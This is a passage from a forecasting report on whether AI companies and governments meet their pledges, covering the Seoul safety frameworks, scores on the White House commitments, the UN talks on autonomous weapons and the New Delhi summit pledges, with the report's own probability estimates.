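The other two graded companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed. On safety frameworks, Alibaba's grade matched Z.ai's and DeepSeek's matched Mistral's, so Z.ai and Mistral, which signed but published nothing, look no better than the two companies that made no promise. As Axios pointed out, several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, and the institute has long pressed for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. The grades are their opinions about quality, so changes in the companies' published wording, which anyone can check, are more useful evidence for a forecaster.

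There is much less evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. In early 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos system, which had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. This shows that a developer can hold back a dangerous model, though commercial caution or government pressure might have led to the same decision even without a framework. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company is following its framework, because few companies let anyone check. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audits, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Only G42 and Anthropic committed to an outside review roughly every year.

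The law now covers some of what companies pledged. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give their frameworks to EU regulators. Future compliance will be a poor test of voluntary promises because companies will have a legal reason to comply.

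### How companies scored on their White House promises

The Seoul signatories also promised to follow eight existing good practices, including having their own testers attack models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), protecting a model's learned parameters (its "weights") and labelling AI-generated content. These closely match the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

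They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws. For each question, they searched for evidence the company itself had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and initially agreed on 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest.

Companies scored 53 per cent on average, ranging from 13 per cent (Apple) to 83 per cent (OpenAI). The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45 per cent.

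| Commitment or question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 13% |

The highest figure is misleading because half the companies made no audio or image models and earned the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent. For protecting model weights, the paper gives 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The lower figure must be right, because 11 companies scored zero and the rest earned at most two of the three points, so the average cannot exceed 21 per cent.

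A score of zero means Wang and colleagues found no public proof, so a company with good but secret security would lose points. They also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undercut it. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point by working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Like the G7's grades on AI promises, the scores show whether companies did something relevant. They can't be used to calculate an on-time rate, because the commitments had no deadline and were to last until laws replaced them.

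The scores have some predictive value because Wang and colleagues collected their evidence before the Seoul deadline. Ten companies made both sets of promises.

| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Seoul framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | On time |
| Anthropic | 80% | On time |
| Google | 77% | On time |
| Microsoft | 73% | On time |
| Amazon | 67% | On time |
| Meta | 67% | On time |
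| IBM | 53% | Partly met |
| Nvidia | 50% | On time or a few weeks late |
| Cohere | 43% | On time |
| Inflection AI | 37% | None |

All six companies that scored above 60 per cent published on time, compared with one or two of the other four. The six are also members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on writing such frameworks, so the score may only reflect which companies had staff working on safety policy. Three of the six had a framework before they signed, so the pattern can be tested on only seven companies.

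## How likely are the open AI pledges to be met on time?

Companies and UN bodies will probably keep most of their open AI promises to publish something. UN talks on autonomous weapons have roughly a one-in-four chance of producing an agreed text by their 2028 date, and only a few per cent chance of producing a binding one. Two demands for international agreements by the end of 2026 will almost certainly not be met. These forecasts and those below are this report's own estimates, based on the record of past promises.

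### Eight open dates

| Promise or demand | Made by | Due |
|---|---|---|
| A binding treaty on autonomous weapons | UN Secretary-General, July 2023 | 2026 |
| An international agreement on "red lines" for AI | Scientists and public figures, September 2025 | End of 2026 |
| "publish statistical insights based on anonymised and aggregated AI usage data" | AI companies in New Delhi, February 2026 | No date given |
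| "evaluate AI systems across different languages and cultural contexts" | The same companies | No date given |
| A yearly report from the UN's scientific panel on AI | UN General Assembly, August 2025 | New York meeting, 2027 |
| "over $200 billion in AI and deep-tech investment" in India | India's electronics minister, February 2026 | February 2028 |
| "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons | 128 states in Geneva, November 2026 | End of 2028 |
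| "$50 billion across the Global South" | Microsoft, February 2026 | 2030 |

The wording of the two company pledges comes from Kumar's *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (2026), and the two sums come from Fortune's reporting. Neither source gives a due date for the company pledges, so the estimates use the next AI summit as the deadline. It opens in Geneva on 21 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

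Only four of the eight are strictly promises. The first two are demands that outsiders made of governments, so nobody breaks a promise if they are not met. The Indian minister said he expected the $200 billion, and Microsoft said it was "on pace" to invest its $50 billion. Two Indian conglomerates also announced sums with distant dates: Reliance $110 billion over seven years, and Adani $100 billion by 2035.

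### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which they can add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. They agreed in November 2013 to take up the subject, held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

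In his July 2023 policy paper, New Agenda for Peace, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes 2026 once as his deadline for a binding deal and once as his deadline for starting negotiations. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, neither has happened.

The expert group had a looser task, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be, according to the mandate reprinted by UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. The group had to report to a review conference at the end of 2026, but governments asked it to finish "preferably before the end of 2025", according to the Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. A United Nations transcript shows that the group adopted its report by consensus on 4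 September 2026, eight months after the preferred date but in time for the review conference.

Supporters of a treaty then pushed for real negotiations. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027, while Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October a UN General Assembly committee voted by 163 to 5 for a resolution urging the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

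Three weeks later the review conference met in Geneva, where any member could block the result. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the wording through the last night. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the final wording is easy to check.

| Date | Proposed task for the experts |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
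| 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| 21 November, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 21 November, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the group now has 2027 and 2028 to write its text, and governments will decide only afterwards whether the text should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called this a significant step. After three years of work, the mandate has changed from "a set of elements of an instrument" to "an instrument".

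### Will the weapons talks finish by 2028?

The expert group has an estimated 47 per cent chance of agreeing a complete text, binding or not, by the end of 2028. This estimate comes from the 13 UN treaty negotiations opened since 2000, the closest past cases.

That rate is too high for the weapons talks, because most of the 13 negotiations had more time. The median negotiation took four years from mandate to delivery. Only two finished within two years, the treaty against corruption in 21 months and the nuclear weapons ban in seven. Two of 13 gives an estimate of 20 per cent, after adding one success and one failure to the count. The three world trade rounds, which also needed consensus, all missed their first date, and the same method gives 20 per cent for them.

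The United States and Russia each have a veto and have used the threat of it to weaken every draft, which makes success less likely. But "an instrument" could be a set of voluntary guidelines, which the United States says it wants, and the group agreed its last report on time. A fair range is 15 to 35 per cent. By the end of 2030, the comparable rates are 53 per cent counting from the mandate and 67 per cent counting from the deadline. Allowing for the vetoes, a fair range is 35 to 55 per cent.

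A binding protocol is much less likely. If the group agrees a text, the chance that it is binding is perhaps 10 to 20 per cent. This estimate is a judgement, because no past cases match closely. Multiplying it by the chance that the group agrees a text gives about 2 to 7 per cent by the end of 2028.

Governments could also leave the convention. Supporters of the arms trade treaty did something similar in 2013, when they took their blocked text to the General Assembly. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials say states should be ready to consider such a step. But this time there is no finished text to move, and the countries that want a treaty have just accepted a process that lasts until 2028. The chance of a binding treaty by then, by any route, is perhaps 3 to 10 per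 cent.

### Red lines and the UN's scientific panel

In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI to ban, and on how to enforce the bans. The closest official promise was made at Seoul, where governments said they would propose shared risk thresholds, but they did not keep it. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 contains no prohibitions.

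The chance of an enforceable agreement by 31 December 2026 is below 1 per cent. To have one by the end of 2028, governments would need to open talks almost at once and then match the pace of the two fastest of the 13 UN negotiations. If the chance of a prompt start is 10 to 20 per cent, and the chance of then finishing in time is 20 per cent, the chance of meeting the 2028 date is 2 to 4 per cent. The table below allows for slightly more uncertainty.

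The UN's AI bodies have an easier task. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise research once a year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the summaries. It scheduled dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The dialogue has no power to make rules, although DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) presents it as the test of whether New Delhi's principles become enforceable global standards.

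A report for the New York meeting has about a 75 to 90 per cent chance of appearing in time. Yoshua Bengio's team published both full editions of its international report shortly before the relevant summit, and two successes in two cases give an estimate of 75 per cent under Laplace's rule of succession. Meetings also usually take place on schedule. The UN has held its yearly climate conference in 31 of the 32 years since 1995, missing only 2020. The American official Michael Kratsios rejected centralised oversight of AI in his New Delhi speech, but one government can't stop a panel from publishing.

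### The New Delhi company pledges

The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names 11 of the companies that signed. Seven had also signed at Seoul: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere. All seven published their safety frameworks on time. The four Indian firms (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket) have no such record. The best comparison for them is the other nine original Seoul signatories, two of which published on time.

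| Group | Seoul record | Estimate per company |
|---|---|---|
| Seven companies that signed both | 7 of 7 | 89% |
| Four Indian companies | 2 of 9 for comparable signatories | 27% |
| All 11, weighted | | 66% |

Some signatories can easily meet the pledge to publish usage data. Anthropic and OpenAI each published an analysis of how people use their chatbots in 2025, before they made the pledge, so they could meet it by publishing another. But four of the seven reliable companies published their Seoul frameworks only in the last days before the Paris summit, and the usage data pledge has no stated date, so it may not produce the same rush. A randomly chosen signatory has about a 50 to 70 per cent chance of publishing new usage data before the Geneva summit, and the chance that all 11 will do so is below 5 per cent.

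The languages pledge is vaguer, and vague promises get high compliance grades. On the three G7 promises about AI in the 2024 and 2025 lists, 19 of the 24 grades given to members were for full compliance. If publishing any test result in an under-represented language counts, a typical signatory has a 75 to 90 per cent chance of meeting the pledge on time. Kumar, however, describes the companies as collaborating on the evaluations and developing tools and benchmarks. The chance that several of them build and publish a benchmark together is perhaps 25 to 45 per cent, a range that includes the 38 per cent of original Seoul signatories whose frameworks had all three core elements.

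Governments also "took note" in New Delhi of several voluntary platforms, including the Global AI Impact Commons, which is meant to help countries copy successful uses of AI. Carnegie Endowment (2026) asks whether it will become another well-intentioned but little-used initiative. The Council on Energy, Environment and Water found continuous activity in 39 per cent of the 203 climate initiatives it examined. The Commons has no deadline, but a reasonable estimate is that it has a 25 to 45 per cent chance of still being visibly active when the Geneva summit opens.

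### The investment figures

Six money targets described above have a known result: the two dates for giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, the goal of 1 per cent for all financial flows, the Gleneagles increase, the $100 billion for climate and the G7's loans for Ukraine. Only the Ukraine loans came close to being on time. Counting them as one success in six, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 25 per cent chance that a similar target will be met on time.

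Governments made those promises, but companies will have to supply most of India's $200 billion. Reliance and Adani made the two biggest pledges. At an even pace, they would spend about $31 billion and $20 billion in the first two years, roughly a quarter of the total. Other investors would have to find the remaining $150 billion by February 2028. The chance that companies will spend $200 billion by then is about 5 to 15 per cent. The minister will probably be able to claim success anyway, because nobody defined "deep-tech" or said whether an announced project counts.

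Microsoft controls its own budget and described an investment programme already under way, so the estimate for its $50 billion pledge should be higher than 25 per cent, but no higher than 50 to 75 per cent. Checking whether the pledge has been met may be difficult, since outsiders would need figures for a group of countries that has no fixed membership.

### The estimates together

The third column gives the unadjusted estimate from past cases. The "late" figures cover delivery up to two years after the due date, including delivery on time.

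| Promise or demand | Closest past cases | Starting rate | Estimate: on time | Estimate: on time or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons treaty by 2026 | UN talks finished within two years | 20% | Below 1% | 3–10% |
| Red lines by the end of 2026 | UN talks finished within two years | 20% | Below 1% | 1–5% |
| Usage data, per company | Seoul frameworks | 66% | 50–70% | 60–75% |
| Language tests, per company | G7 promises on AI | 77% | 75–90% | 80–95% |
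| UN panel's 2027 report | Bengio's reports | 75% | 75–90% | 90–97% |
| $200 billion in India | Money targets | 25% | 5–15% | 15–30% |
| Weapons instrument by 2028 | UN treaty talks | 20–47% | 15–35% | 35–55% |
| Microsoft's $50 billion | Money targets | 25% | 50–75% | 65–85% |

The company pledges are only slightly more likely to be met if late delivery counts. Of the seven original Seoul signatories that missed the deadline, only xAI later published a finished framework, so a company that hasn't published by the Geneva summit has about a 22 per cent chance of doing so afterwards. Treaty talks that miss their deadline more often reach a result later.

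### Is AI different?

These comparisons may all be unfair, because AI is unlike tariffs or aid. Three things should make the AI pledges more likely to be met. A handful of companies build the most capable models, so few organisations have to act. Publishing a document costs them almost nothing, and journalists and campaigners watch AI closely.

The first two are real advantages, but the Seoul rate already reflects them, so raising the estimates would count them twice. The ozone treaty also benefited from involving few firms, but CFC makers could sell substitutes for the product they gave up. An AI developer that holds back a model has nothing similar to sell in its place, so having few firms will help more with pledges to publish than with pledges to stop. Attention has a weaker record of getting pledges met. Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had not published a full framework by December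 2025, despite the coverage, and plastics and climate talks have also struggled despite plenty of attention.

Rivalry between states should make AI pledges less likely to be met, but its effect depends on what governments are promising. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which set no numerical targets or deadlines for them. In Geneva, the proposed text would have restricted weapons, but after American and Russian objections the restrictions were dropped and the timetable stayed. A forecaster who looks only at dates will therefore underestimate the effect of rivalry.

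Vague terms make a promise easier to keep on time but less useful once kept. Fast change in AI mostly affects what happens after a promise is kept. For example, within about two years, four of the six companies with complete Seoul frameworks had weakened their promises to stop.

The G7 grades offer a rough test of the objection that AI is a special case. Compliance with digital and AI promises averages somewhere between 74 and 80 per cent, against 78 per cent for all subjects, so there is no sign that compliance is better or worse for AI. Only 22 digital promises have grades, so a modest difference could be hidden. That possibility justifies adjusting an estimate by a few points when a promise concerns AI, but not ignoring the record of past promises.

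### What a delay costs

Smallpox eradication came ten months late and was as valuable as it would have been on time, but a rule about AI may lose value while governments negotiate it. If a leading developer releases a stronger model every four months, a text that is eight months late, the median delay in UN treaty talks, arrives two models after the one its drafters had in mind. If the text is two years late, the gap is six models.

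When Anthropic restricted access to its flaw-finding Mythos system in early 2026, governments had no agreed standard for judging the decision, because the risk thresholds that ministers were due to propose a year earlier were still missing. Those thresholds might not have covered hacking, since the Seoul examples were biological and chemical weapons, but governments had not settled that question either.

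Delay in the weapons talks could also increase opposition to a ban, because more governments will have a reason to resist one if many armies buy autonomous weapons before 2028. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Campaigners told ABC News that drones able to strike on their own are already in use in a few conflicts, although armies have not adopted them widely.

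Delay does less harm to some rules than to others. A requirement that a human approve each strike would mean much the same for the weapons of 2026 and 2030, whereas a limit tied to one model's test scores could be out of date within months. Negotiators who expect to finish late therefore have a reason to write rules that don't depend on the details of current technology.

### Revising the estimates

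The first two deadlines are 31 December 2026. If neither agreement exists by then, both demands count as missed and the 2028 column becomes the new forecast. Almost nothing else should change, because the estimates are already based on this result.

By the Geneva summit in June 2027, there will be 11 results from New Delhi to add to the 16 from Seoul. If the correlation between companies is 0.3, as assumed for the Copenhagen pledges, the Seoul results are equivalent to about three independent cases, and the New Delhi results would add nearly three more. On that basis, the Seoul record gives a 54 per cent chance that a company will publish on time. This would fall to 47 per cent if only four of the 11 companies publish usage data before the summit, and rise to 67 per cent if ten do. The calculation needs a count of only those documents that companies published after February 2026, since older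 ones are not evidence of whether they kept the pledge.

The best early sign of how the weapons talks will end is a change in what the veto holders accept. If Russia agrees to the word "protocol" in 2027, the chance of a binding result should rise well above 7 per cent. If the group spends its first year disputing the agenda, as the review conference did on its first day, the estimate of 15 to 35 per cent should fall towards the lower end of that range or below it. A lack of visible agreement is a poorer guide, because most UN talks that finish on time do so at the last moment. A draft still full of disputed text in brackets in the summer of 2028 would be normal.

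If governments have not agreed a text by the end of 2028, they will probably extend the mandate. The original promise would then count as missed, even if they met the new date. Other talks that ran late had about a 33 per cent chance of finishing in the next year. The chance here would be lower because the same two governments would still hold a veto. One more failure would lower the success rate for UN treaty talks only from 47 to 44 per cent, and a success would raise it to 50.
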